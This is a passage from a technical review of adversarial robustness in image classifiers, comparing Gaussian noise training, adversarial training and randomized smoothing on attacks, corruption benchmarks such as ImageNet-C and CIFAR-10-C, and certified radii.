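where δ is the attack, ν is the defence's noise and the gradient is with respect to the image. In other words, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. At each step, the attack draws the noise many times, computes a gradient for each draw and moves along their mean. They call this expectation over transformation. The random error in the mean shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so 100 draws make it ten times smaller than a single draw does, at 100 times the cost per step. The final test should also use fresh draws, because an image that fools the network once may not fool it the next time.

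Athalye and colleagues used this method against a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image, and reduced its accuracy to 0%. Noise at test time can still be useful. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, regard noise training alone as an ineffective defence, but they also add noise at test time. This is a form of randomized smoothing, and its guarantee does not depend on any particular attack failing.

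### Noise inside the network

Noise can also go into a network's internal layers. In *May the Noise be with you*, Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023) add Gaussian noise to the first layer during training. They calculate its effect with formulas instead of random draws, treating every internal value as Gaussian and computing its mean and variance layer by layer, with an approximation at each ReLU. The loss is the squared error of the mean outputs minus the average probability that the correct class's output exceeds each of the others. They switch the noise off at test time.

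In their derivation, Arous and colleagues say that the output variances depend only on the noise level, but in an exact calculation they would also depend on the weights, because large weights amplify the noise. If the variances are fixed, the probability term rewards only a larger difference between the clean outputs, and nothing in the loss discourages the network from amplifying noise. Their gradient formulas, however, let the noise depend on the weights, so it is unclear which version the experiments used.

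Even with exact variances, internal noise has a weakness that noise on the pixels doesn't have. Multiplying a ReLU network's first-layer weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves its clean predictions and its response to attacks unchanged, but noise added between the two layers then has only a tenth of its former effect. Training can therefore reduce the loss under noise without making the network any more robust.

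Arous and colleagues report that small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 became more robust to FGSM and PGD as the noise level increased, and they describe this robustness as similar to that of adversarial training. However, their direct comparison, which they say is not meant to be quantitative, covers only clean accuracy on MNIST. That accuracy fell under both methods as the noise level or attack radius increased. PGD is a reasonable first test of a network with its noise off, but they do not report attacks with the larger numbers of steps and restarts that exposed the weakness of the logit penalties.

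They did design an adaptive attack (one built for a specific defence), but they used it on a different kind of network, which keeps its noise on at test time. The attack takes a single FGSM step along the gradient of their noise formula, so it targets the average without any sampling. On MNIST with σ = 0.6, the noisy network was almost as vulnerable as one with no defence. This is further evidence against relying on noise at test time without a proof, but it doesn't show whether the network they propose as a replacement for adversarial training is robust.

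Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, studied whether the shape of internal noise matters. Working mainly with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, they trained a network, attacked its training images and recorded how the attacks changed the values in its second layer. They then added Gaussian noise with the same pattern of variances and correlations to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean images. They kept the weights up to the noisy layer fixed, so the network could not reduce the noise's effect by rescaling them.

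The table gives accuracy at a radius of 0.16, with the same total variance for each type of noise. AutoAttack includes AutoPGD (the self-adjusting version of PGD) and the gradient-free Square Attack.

| Noise in the second layer | AutoPGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6% |
| Independent, equal variances | 4% | 59% |
| Independent, variances matched to the attacks | 8% | 71% |
| Variances and correlations matched to the attacks | 33% | 75% |

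Correlated noise clearly did best against AutoPGD, but plain Gaussian noise on the pixels was generally better against weak and moderate attacks. The correlation pattern need not come from attacks, since noise modelled on the network's response to ordinary Gaussian noise gave comparable protection. Preble and colleagues also saw a benefit from correlated noise in a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, but did not compare that network with adversarial training.

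These networks appear to keep their noise on during testing, and Preble and colleagues describe no averaging over noise draws within the attacks. The gradient attacks may therefore make the networks look more robust than they are. More noise improved accuracy against the gradient attacks but not consistently against Square Attack, which would fit this explanation. However, AutoPGD still lowered accuracy far more than Square Attack did, so the noise did not hide the gradients completely.

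Preble and colleagues do not present their method as a substitute for adversarial training. Under PGD at a radius of 0.1, their network was 57% accurate, compared with 74% for an adversarially trained network. An attack that averaged over the noise could only widen that gap.

### Which claims have survived

No noise-based substitute has matched adversarial training under attacks as strong as those adversarial training has withstood. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at a radius of 0.031. The most serious remaining challenge comes from the results of Shafahi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which need to be tested with AutoAttack. The claim by Arous and colleagues needs to be tested with a stronger attack and compared directly with adversarial training.

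Noise training does move the nearest errors somewhat further away, as Carlini and Wagner's measurements show. This can make a large difference against very small attacks. On the artificial visual task of Kindermans and Staats, training with σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under attacks of ℓ2 length 0.15 from 12.9% to 92.8%. The training noise had a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the attacks.

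## Benchmark tests on corrupted images

Camera shake, fog and excessive compression often degrade photographs, even without random noise or an attack. Researchers have tested both training methods on such images, and at first their results conflicted. Some found that adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images, while others measured severe losses. The reported benefit of noise training ranged from small to large. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the attack radius, the share of clean images in training, the dataset and the scoring method.

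### How the benchmarks work

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 effects to ImageNet's validation images. They also made CIFAR-10-C, a version for the smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Category | Effects |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

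Each effect has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set.

Many corruptions change an image much more than a typical adversarial attack does. Kireev and colleagues found that foggy images in CIFAR-10-C differ from the clean originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 2.8 at the lowest severity and 10.2 at the highest. The usual ℓ2 attack radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so a network can withstand every attack of that size and still misclassify foggy images.

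Hendrycks and Dietterich also proposed the mean corruption error (mCE), which adjusts for some effects being harder than others. For each effect, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The mCE is the average of these 15 ratios, so lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

The benchmarks are meant to measure how well a network handles effects it was not trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the 15 effects, and supply four others (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for choosing settings. Gaussian noise training goes against this advice, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15. It also improves accuracy on shot and impulse noise, so a fairer comparison leaves out all three noise effects and uses accuracy on the other 12.

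### Gains in noise and blur, losses in fog and contrast

Ford and colleagues compared both methods on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions except Gaussian noise. The second row of the table shows their average results for the corruptions outside the noise category.

| Test images | Standard training | Noise training, σ up to 0.1 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All effects tested | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.9% |
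| Effects other than noise | 80.7% | 79.4% | 81.8% |
| Fog, highest severity | 76.6% | 38.0% | 44.2% |
| Contrast, highest severity | 85.7% | 19.4% | 55.3% |

The two methods have nearly equal overall averages, but noise training's gain comes entirely from the noise tests. When those tests are excluded, noise training does slightly worse than standard training. Adversarial training keeps a gain of about one point because it helps more with blur. Both methods do much worse than standard training in heavy fog and at the highest severity of the contrast effect, and noise training does worse than adversarial training on both.

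The strength of the noise also matters. When Ford and colleagues raised the upper limit on σ from 0.1 to 0.4, overall accuracy fell to 74.7%, below that of standard training.

The ImageNet-C tests covered only noise training, because the researchers knew of no public ImageNet network that resisted strong attacks. Average accuracy across 11 types of corruption, including shot and impulse noise, rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Without those two, the average rose from 46.4% to 49.4%. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on the fog corruption and from 45.2% to 39.0% on the contrast corruption.

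These figures come from applying the effects to images in memory. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, and on those the gain was only 3.9 points, from 38.8% to 42.7%. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, compression cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference. Compression also hurt the standard network, and the average losses from noise training in fog and contrast almost disappeared. Two researchers could therefore test the same networks on ImageNet-C, one with the compressed files and one without, and disagree about whether noise training harms accuracy in fog.

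Adversarial training can look better or worse than standard training depending on the score used. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports average accuracies on CIFAR-10-C of 77% for standard training, 83% for noise training and 81% for adversarial training. It also reports the mCE, using the standard network instead of AlexNet as the baseline, so standard training scores 100% and lower is better. Noise training scored 98%, a slight improvement, and adversarial training scored 108%, which is worse than standard training.

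The mCE gives great weight to corruptions that the baseline network handles well. On brightened images, adversarial training raised the error rate from 5% to 13%, an increase of only eight points that multiplied the error by about 2.6. On shot noise, it cut the error rate from 32% to 17%, a drop of 15 points that only roughly halved the error. Because the mCE averages ratios, the increase on brightened images outweighs the reduction on shot noise.

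### Tuned noise training on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues found a much larger benefit from noise training and a clear loss from adversarial training. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of each batch. Of the noise levels they tried, σ = 0.5 worked best. The table shows accuracy on the published JPEG files and includes two versions of their own method, adversarial noise training.

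| Training (ResNet-50) | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without the noise category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 29.1% | 32.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Adversarial noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial noise, neighbouring pixels linked | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |

About three fifths of noise training's ten-point gain comes from the noise category. Still, the gain of 4.8 points on the other effects is substantial, and accuracy on clean images barely fell. Accuracy rose on all four kinds of blur but hardly changed on fog or contrast.

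The training recipe explains some of the difference between these results and those of Ford and colleagues. Rusak and colleagues applied their recipe to Inception v3, the architecture Ford and colleagues had used, and tested it on the same JPEG files. With σ = 0.4, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5%, about twice the gain Ford and colleagues had found. Ford and colleagues had used a different mix of noise levels, included no fully clean images, and trained from random starting weights. Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained a ResNet-50 from random weights than when they further trained an existing network, but they did not isolate the effect of each difference.

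The adversarially trained ResNet-50, which had withstood nearly all attacks of radius 0.001, did worse than the standard network on most types of corruption. Its accuracy was 5.8% on fog, compared with 45.8% for the standard network, and 7.8% on contrast, compared with 39.1%. It did better than the standard network on frosted-glass blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. A larger adversarially trained network, a ResNet-152, also did poorly on fog, with an accuracy of 4.6%.

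Low clean accuracy explains part of this result. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 16 points behind on clean images and ten points behind on corrupted ones, so corruption reduced its accuracy by fewer points. A smaller drop is little help to a user by itself, since a network that always gives the same answer loses no accuracy to corruption. More importantly, Rusak and colleagues tested published networks that other groups had trained to resist attacks, and did not adjust the attack radius to suit corrupted images.

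On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, noise training raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%, while adversarial training lowered it to 75.6%. Ford and colleagues had also found that adversarially trained MNIST networks performed poorly in noise.

### Learning the worst noise distribution

Adversarial noise training is a compromise between the two methods. Instead of the most harmful change to each image, it looks for the most harmful distribution of noise, and then draws random samples from it. The objective is

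min over θ of max over φ of E[ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ drawn from p_φ,

where p_φ is the noise distribution produced by a small second network, the generator, with parameters φ. Training works as follows:

1. The generator receives Gaussian random numbers and transforms them. In the basic version, it applies the same transformation separately at each pixel, so the noise at one pixel is independent of the noise at any other.
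2. The computer scales the result to a fixed ℓ2 length of 135, which is about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.
3. It updates the generator to raise the classifier's average loss on the noisy images.
4. It updates the classifier to lower that loss. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions of the generator.
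5. At regular intervals, it replaces the generator with a new one trained from scratch.

The generator never receives the image, so it can't tailor noise to a particular picture and can learn only which kinds of noise harm the classifier most on average. The earlier generators stop the classifier from forgetting noise it has already learned to handle. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 51.1% to 48.9%.

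Learned adversarial noise is much more harmful than Gaussian noise. Rusak and colleagues found that, for a standard ResNet-50, a noise vector had to have a length of 39.0 to cause an error on the median image if the noise was Gaussian, but only 15.7 if it was adversarial. Training with Gaussian noise raised these lengths to 74.8 and 31.8, and adversarial noise training raised them to 136.7 and 95.4.

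Adversarial noise training raised accuracy in the noise category by about six points over Gaussian noise training, but raised accuracy on the other 12 effects by only 0.6 points. A second version of the generator could link the noise within blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, which produces patterns a little like snow. It improved accuracy on snow from 36% to 39% but did no better overall. Combining this version with training on images repainted in random artistic styles gave the best result, 52.6%. On MNIST-C, adversarial noise training did no better than ordinary noise training.

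### Tuning the attack radius

Kireev and colleagues showed that adversarial training with a small attack radius improves accuracy on corrupted images. With ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, corruption accuracy was 82.7% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, compared with 73.8% at the standard 8/255 and 74.6% with standard training. Clean accuracy at the smaller radius was 93.3%. The attack at this radius needs only one step, which kept training time to 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training.

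They also tuned ℓ2 attacks and noise training. The last column below averages their results for the 12 effects outside the noise category.

| Training (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy | All 15 effects | 12 effects without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 74.6% | 80.1% |
| Noise on every image | 92.5% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Noise on half of the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.9% |
| ℓ2 adversarial, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% |

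Training with Gaussian noise on half of the images gives the highest average accuracy over all 15 effects, but its lead over adversarial training comes from the three noise effects. The two methods are level on the other 12. This is the fairest comparison available on CIFAR-10-C, because Kireev and colleagues tuned both methods and used the same architecture. However, they chose the settings using the same effects they tested on. When they chose the attack radius again using the four spare effects, the CIFAR-10 results did not change.

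No single radius suits every effect. Among the ℓ2 radii tested, accuracy on impulse noise was highest at 0.5, while accuracy on frost peaked between 0.05 and 0.08. Accuracy on fog and contrast fell at every radius. On contrast, it fell from 76.4% to 72.3% at a radius of 0.01 and to 50.5% at 0.5. Tuning reduces the losses that Ford and colleagues found but doesn't remove them. Adding noise to half of the images caused similar losses, with accuracy of 66.3% on contrast and 78.7% on fog, compared with 88.5% on fog under standard training.

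Both methods also made the networks' confidence more accurate, which helps users judge when to distrust a prediction. Calibration error measures the average gap between a network's confidence in its answers and the share that are right. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 16.6% after standard training, 10.5% after ℓ2 adversarial training and 9.1% after training with noise on half of the images.

### Overfitting to one noise level

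The two forms of noise training differ by 4.5 points, which is more than the gap between noise training and adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues attribute the 4.5-point difference to σ-overfitting, the tendency of a network to do worse at noise levels other than the one it was trained on.

Adding noise to every training image does the most harm on blurred images. Adding it to only half of them raised accuracy from 72.0% to 82.2% under motion blur and from 76.0% to 85.2% under zoom blur. One likely reason is that blur removes fine grain, so blurred images differ even more than clean ones from the noisy training images.

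The problem is more severe on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. With noise on every training image, the best σ that Kireev and colleagues found was only 0.001, and even this lowered accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 46.7%. With noise on half of the training images, they could use much heavier noise, and accuracy rose to 55.2%. This network still did worse at intermediate noise, with a loss at σ = 0.2 about 1.6 times its loss at σ = 0.45.

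Adversarial training showed no such pattern on ImageNet-100 either. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the size of the perturbations used in training explains the difference. Their best ℓ2 radius for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 has a typical ℓ2 norm of 2.77, so the noisy images are much farther from the originals. A network trained only on such noisy images may not learn to classify the originals well.

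Rusak and colleagues found that varying σ did not help on ImageNet. Drawing σ from five values between 0.08 and 0.38 gave 45.2% accuracy on corruptions outside the noise category, compared with 47.1% for a fixed σ of 0.5. The fixed σ was higher than all five values, so the strength of the noise may explain the difference better than whether σ varied.

### Why ImageNet gives a different ranking

On ImageNet-100, adversarial training barely improved corruption accuracy, even with a tuned radius. The best ℓ2 network reached 48.4%, less than one point above standard training and nearly seven points below the network trained with noise on half of its images. However, noise training lowered clean accuracy on this dataset to 83.8%, compared with 86.3% for adversarial training and 86.6% for standard training.

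Part of noise training's lead must come from the noise category, which these averages include. On the full ImageNet dataset, Rusak and colleagues found a gain of 4.8 points on the other corruptions, so noise training would probably still be ahead without the noise category. Their poor result for adversarial training therefore can't be entirely due to the choice of radius. A well-chosen radius avoids the ten-point loss they measured, but on ImageNet pictures it has not produced a gain close to the one on CIFAR-10.

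Neither method helped much with changes other than the 15 effects. Kireev and colleagues tested the ImageNet-100 networks on paintings, sculptures and other depictions of the same classes. The networks given standard training and ℓ2 adversarial training both scored 33.2%, and the network trained with noise on half of the images scored 32.6%. All three scored between 5% and 6% on difficult natural photographs with unusual backgrounds or hidden objects. Noise training did slightly better on images repainted in artistic styles, scoring 18.9%, compared with 17.7% for adversarial training and 16.6% for standard training.

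An earlier result suggests that adversarial training can help with small everyday changes even when it fails against strong attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences of images in which each frame slightly tilts, shifts or otherwise alters the picture, and counted how often a network's prediction changed. They tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken. Its predictions changed 41% less often than those of an ordinary network.

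### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern of gains and losses to the frequencies that each corruption alters. A Fourier transform splits an image into a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad, gradual changes in brightness, such as the fade from a bright sky to a dark field. High frequencies are fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next.

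Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, so a larger share of it is at high ones. Many kinds of blur also act mainly on high frequencies, because they remove fine detail, while fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies. According to Yin and colleagues, both noise training and adversarial training teach a network to ignore high frequencies and rely more on low ones. This should improve accuracy on images corrupted by noise or blur and reduce it on images corrupted by fog or contrast changes.

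Standard networks use high frequencies. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet pictures until people could hardly see what remained, and a network trained on these pictures still classified more than half correctly.

One test of the explanation added a single wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with an ℓ2 length of 4. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies and slightly increased them at the lowest. A second test added random noise of length 8 restricted to a band of frequencies. When the band covered only the very lowest frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks.

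In a third experiment, Yin and colleagues used no noise or attacks in training, but put a filter in front of a network to remove high frequencies from every image. Its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83.0%, almost the same as the 82.9% from noise training, and it also lost accuracy on the fog and contrast corruptions. This is strong evidence that ignoring high frequencies can produce the general pattern. However, the two networks did well on different corruptions. The filtered network scored 74.5% on shot noise and 89.3% on Gaussian blur, while the noise-trained network scored 92.3% and 79.1%. Noise training must therefore teach a network something more specific than ignoring high frequencies.

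The explanation works less well for low-frequency effects. If a network fails in fog because it has never trained on low-frequency changes, training on such changes should help. Yin and colleagues created random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on foggy images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies carry so much of the information in natural images. The arrangement of the fog may also matter, since random noise can match its frequencies without looking like fog.

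Frequency also does not explain adversarial examples. PGD attacks on the standard network contained more high-frequency energy than natural images do. An attacker could still get around a filter that removes high frequencies by using lower ones, because the network made errors at nearly every frequency. After adversarial training, the changes that PGD found were concentrated at low frequencies.

Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, found that a network's preference for certain frequencies depends on the dataset and architecture as well as the training method. They measured this preference from the Fourier transform of the network's gradient with respect to its input. Their finding could help to explain why adversarial training does so much better on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C, although they did not set out to explain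 that difference.

### More varied training images

If noise training and adversarial training both make a network rely more on low frequencies, training on a wider mixture of image changes might avoid the losses in accuracy. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image edits during training. They removed its brightness and contrast edits because these appear in the benchmark. AutoAugment reached 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 83% for noise training, and its mCE was 64%. It raised accuracy on fog from 90% to 95% and on contrast from 82% to 95%.

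Kireev and colleagues obtained similar results with AugMix, which blends several randomly edited copies of an image. When training also penalised the model for giving the copies different predictions, accuracy reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 59.3% on ImageNet-100-C, higher than with either noise training or adversarial training. Some of the edits may resemble the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that one AugMix edit, which reduces the number of colour levels, looks much like JPEG compression.

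Adding adversarial training can improve these methods further. Kireev and colleagues designed a single-step version that attacks the values inside the network as well as the pixels. Combining it with AugMix and the penalty raised accuracy to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C.

### How many noisy images are needed

In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) returned to the question of how much noise to use. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with between 0% and 100% of the training images corrupted by Gaussian noise (σ of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5), blur, or salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. They trained ten networks for each setting to average out chance differences.

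Corrupting 10% of the training images was enough to greatly reduce the loss on a fully corrupted test set, with little effect on performance on clean images. For Gaussian noise, even 5% brought a large improvement. Increasing the share of noisy images further helped little, and with σ = 0.5 it began to harm performance on clean images. These results support the advice to keep clean images in each batch. They also suggest that Rusak and colleagues and Kireev and colleagues, who added noise to half of each batch, may have used more noisy images than a network needs.

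However, the two earlier groups were trying to improve accuracy on unfamiliar types of corruption, while Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues tested each network on the type it had trained on. A network might learn to handle Gaussian noise from a few thousand noisy pictures but need many more before it also improves on blur or snow.

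## Proofs of robustness for noise-trained classifiers

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by a vote among the network's answers on noisy copies of it. From the share of copies that agree, one can calculate a distance within which no attack changes the result of the vote. High noise accuracy gives no such guarantee for the network's answer on a single altered image, because an error can still lie very close to the original.

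Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, using methods from differential privacy, and Li and colleagues proved a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

### From noisy copies to a certified radius

The network that classifies the noisy copies is the base network. To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues proceed as follows:

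1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, run them through the base network, and call the most common prediction A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the network assigns to A. New copies are necessary because the class that happened to win the first count would otherwise get too high an estimate.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on pA, the true probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to A. The calculation allows a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
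4. If the bound is above one half, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The radius comes from their theorem. Let pA be the probability of the top class and pB the probability of the runner-up. The vote then returns A for every change to the image whose ℓ2 length is less than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB = 1 − pA and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). For σ = 0.5, a pA of 0.90 gives a radius of about 0.64, and a pA of 0.99 gives about 1.16.

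These figures assume that pA is known exactly. If the network assigns 90 of 100 copies to A, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.78 and the radius falls to 0.38. With 90,000 of 100,000 copies, the radius is 0.63. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on pA stays slightly below 1, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this limit only to about 4.35σ.

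Cohen and colleagues use the two-class formula for any number of classes by treating all the classes other than A as one, which can make the certified radius smaller. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this simpler formula certifies nothing when pA is one half or less, while the full formula still can. For example, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.45 and pB = 0.10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.29. Cohen and colleagues found that most of the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up, in which case the simplification reduces the radius only slightly.

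### The proof for two classes

An attack δ moves the centre of the noisy copies from x to x + δ. The proof must show that the base network still assigns more than half of the moved copies to A. It assumes only that the network assigns at least a share pA of the copies around x to A, so it considers the worst case, which is the network that meets this condition but assigns the smallest share of the copies around x + δ to A.

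Such a network should assign A to points that noise often reaches from x but rarely from x + δ. The ratio of a point's likelihood under noise around x to its likelihood under noise around x + δ depends only on the point's position along the direction of δ. The worst network therefore assigns A to everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, so it is a linear classifier. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, makes this step rigorous.

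In this worst case, the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x, by the half-space formula. The attack moves the noisy copies straight towards it, and the probability of A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With a flat boundary, A's share of the vote is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the worst case, because any other network that meets the condition gives A at least as many votes. The formula therefore holds for every network, whereas Ford and colleagues needed a nearly flat boundary to estimate the distance to the nearest error.

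Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) give another proof in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They show that Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. When pA is 0.90, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28. It must fall to zero before A loses its majority, so the image has to move a distance of at least 1.28σ.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that no better formula exists if pA and pB are the only facts known about the network. For any attack longer than R, some network with the same probabilities would change its vote. In the example with σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.90, the earlier formula from Li and colleagues gives a radius of about 0.52 instead of 0.64. But an individual network can be much more robust than its certified radius indicates. Cohen and colleagues constructed one whose vote is the same for every input, although its certified radius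 at one point can be made arbitrarily small.

### The guarantee applies to the vote

The base network can still have errors inside the certified radius. Suppose again that its only errors near an image form a flat slab that starts 0.05 away and is 0.001 thick. An attacker who moves the image into the slab fools the base network. But with σ = 0.1, only about 0.4% of the noisy copies of the moved image land in the slab, so the vote is still correct. The vote's certified radius around the original image is 0.27.

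The certificate therefore applies only to predictions made with the noise and the voting. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues runs the base network of noise-trained classifiers once on the clean image, so the certificate does not cover its results.

### Why the base network needs noise training

The theorem holds no matter how the base network was trained, but the radius is useful only if the network assigns most noisy copies to the correct class. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97. A network trained only on clean images often misclassifies the noisy copies because they are so unlike its training data.

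Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base networks on Gaussian noise with the same σ as the vote. They also justified the ordinary training loss mathematically. The average loss over noisy copies is never lower than the loss of the average prediction, so reducing the average loss tends to raise the average probability of the correct class, which is a smooth approximation to the share of correct votes.

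Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. These were the results for a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet pictures in 2019:

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

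A change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 steps or a thousand pixels by eight steps each. Later methods have raised certified accuracy at all these radii, but at the time no other kind of certificate worked on full-size ImageNet images.

More noise allows larger certified radii but destroys more of the image. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 gave 83% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy at radius 0.25. No image could be certified at radius 0.5, because the largest certifiable radius is 3.8σ, or 0.46. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell to 47%, but 14% of images had a certified radius of at least 1.5.

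### Adversarial training of the vote

Salman and colleagues improved these results by attacking the vote during training. Let F(x) be the probability that the base network gives to the correct class, and let ν be the noise. Their attack looks for a change δ, no longer than ε, that maximises

−log E[F(x + δ + ν)].

They estimate the average from one to eight noise draws, follow its gradient with an attack such as PGD, and then train the network on the attacked image with the same noise added. The order of the logarithm and the average matters. Cohen and colleagues had found that an attack maximising the average loss, E[−log F(x + δ + ν)], was ineffective. A single noisy copy can dominate the average loss if the network gives the correct class a probability near zero on it, even though that copy accounts for only one vote.

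On CIFAR-10, this training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1.0. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 exceeded the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' networks under an actual attack, so the networks must have become more robust.

Salman and colleagues also trained the base network with ordinary adversarial training and then smoothed it. This worked less well than their own method at every radius, even when they added noise to the attacked training images. A larger ε in their own method improved certified accuracy at large radii and reduced it at small ones.

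### Penalties for inconsistent predictions

Two other methods make the votes more consistent without using attacks. Li and colleagues use stability training, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images:

loss = L(θ, x, y) + γD(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here δ is Gaussian noise, D is the cross-entropy between the network's predicted probabilities for the clean and noisy images, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The network learns the labels from clean images and learns to make the same predictions on noisy copies. Li and colleagues do not claim that stability training alone protects against attacks.

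Consistency training, which Jeong and Shin proposed in 2020, penalises inconsistent predictions under noise. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared it with noise training and Salman and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10. The table gives the best certified accuracy at each radius for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The row for radius 0 is clean accuracy.

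| ℓ2 radius | Noise training | Adversarial training of the vote | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% | 73.4% | 75.8% |
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 57.0% | 57.5% |
| 1.0 | 23.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| 1.5 | 13.1% | 24.0% | 22.9% |
| 2.0 | 6.0% | 18.4% | 16.6% |

Noise training does better here than it did in 2019, probably because Sun and colleagues used four noisy copies of each image at a time. Adversarial training leads by seven points at radius 0.5, less than half the gap Salman and colleagues reported. They had also chosen the best network at each radius from a much larger range of settings than Cohen and colleagues tried. Adversarial training still has a clear advantage at large radii, but noise training gives the highest clean accuracy and matches adversarial training at radius 0.25.

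Consistency training achieves nearly the same gains without an attack. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy was 44.0% at radius 1.0, compared with 43.3% for adversarial training, and 24.2% at radius 2.0, compared with 26.9%. Much of the benefit of adversarial training for certified accuracy on these datasets therefore seems achievable with random noise and a suitable penalty.

### When noise training harms the vote

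Noise training helps smoothing only on some kinds of data. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, studied how noise training affects the clean accuracy of the vote. They considered two classes and assumed that training finds the best possible classifier for the data it receives.

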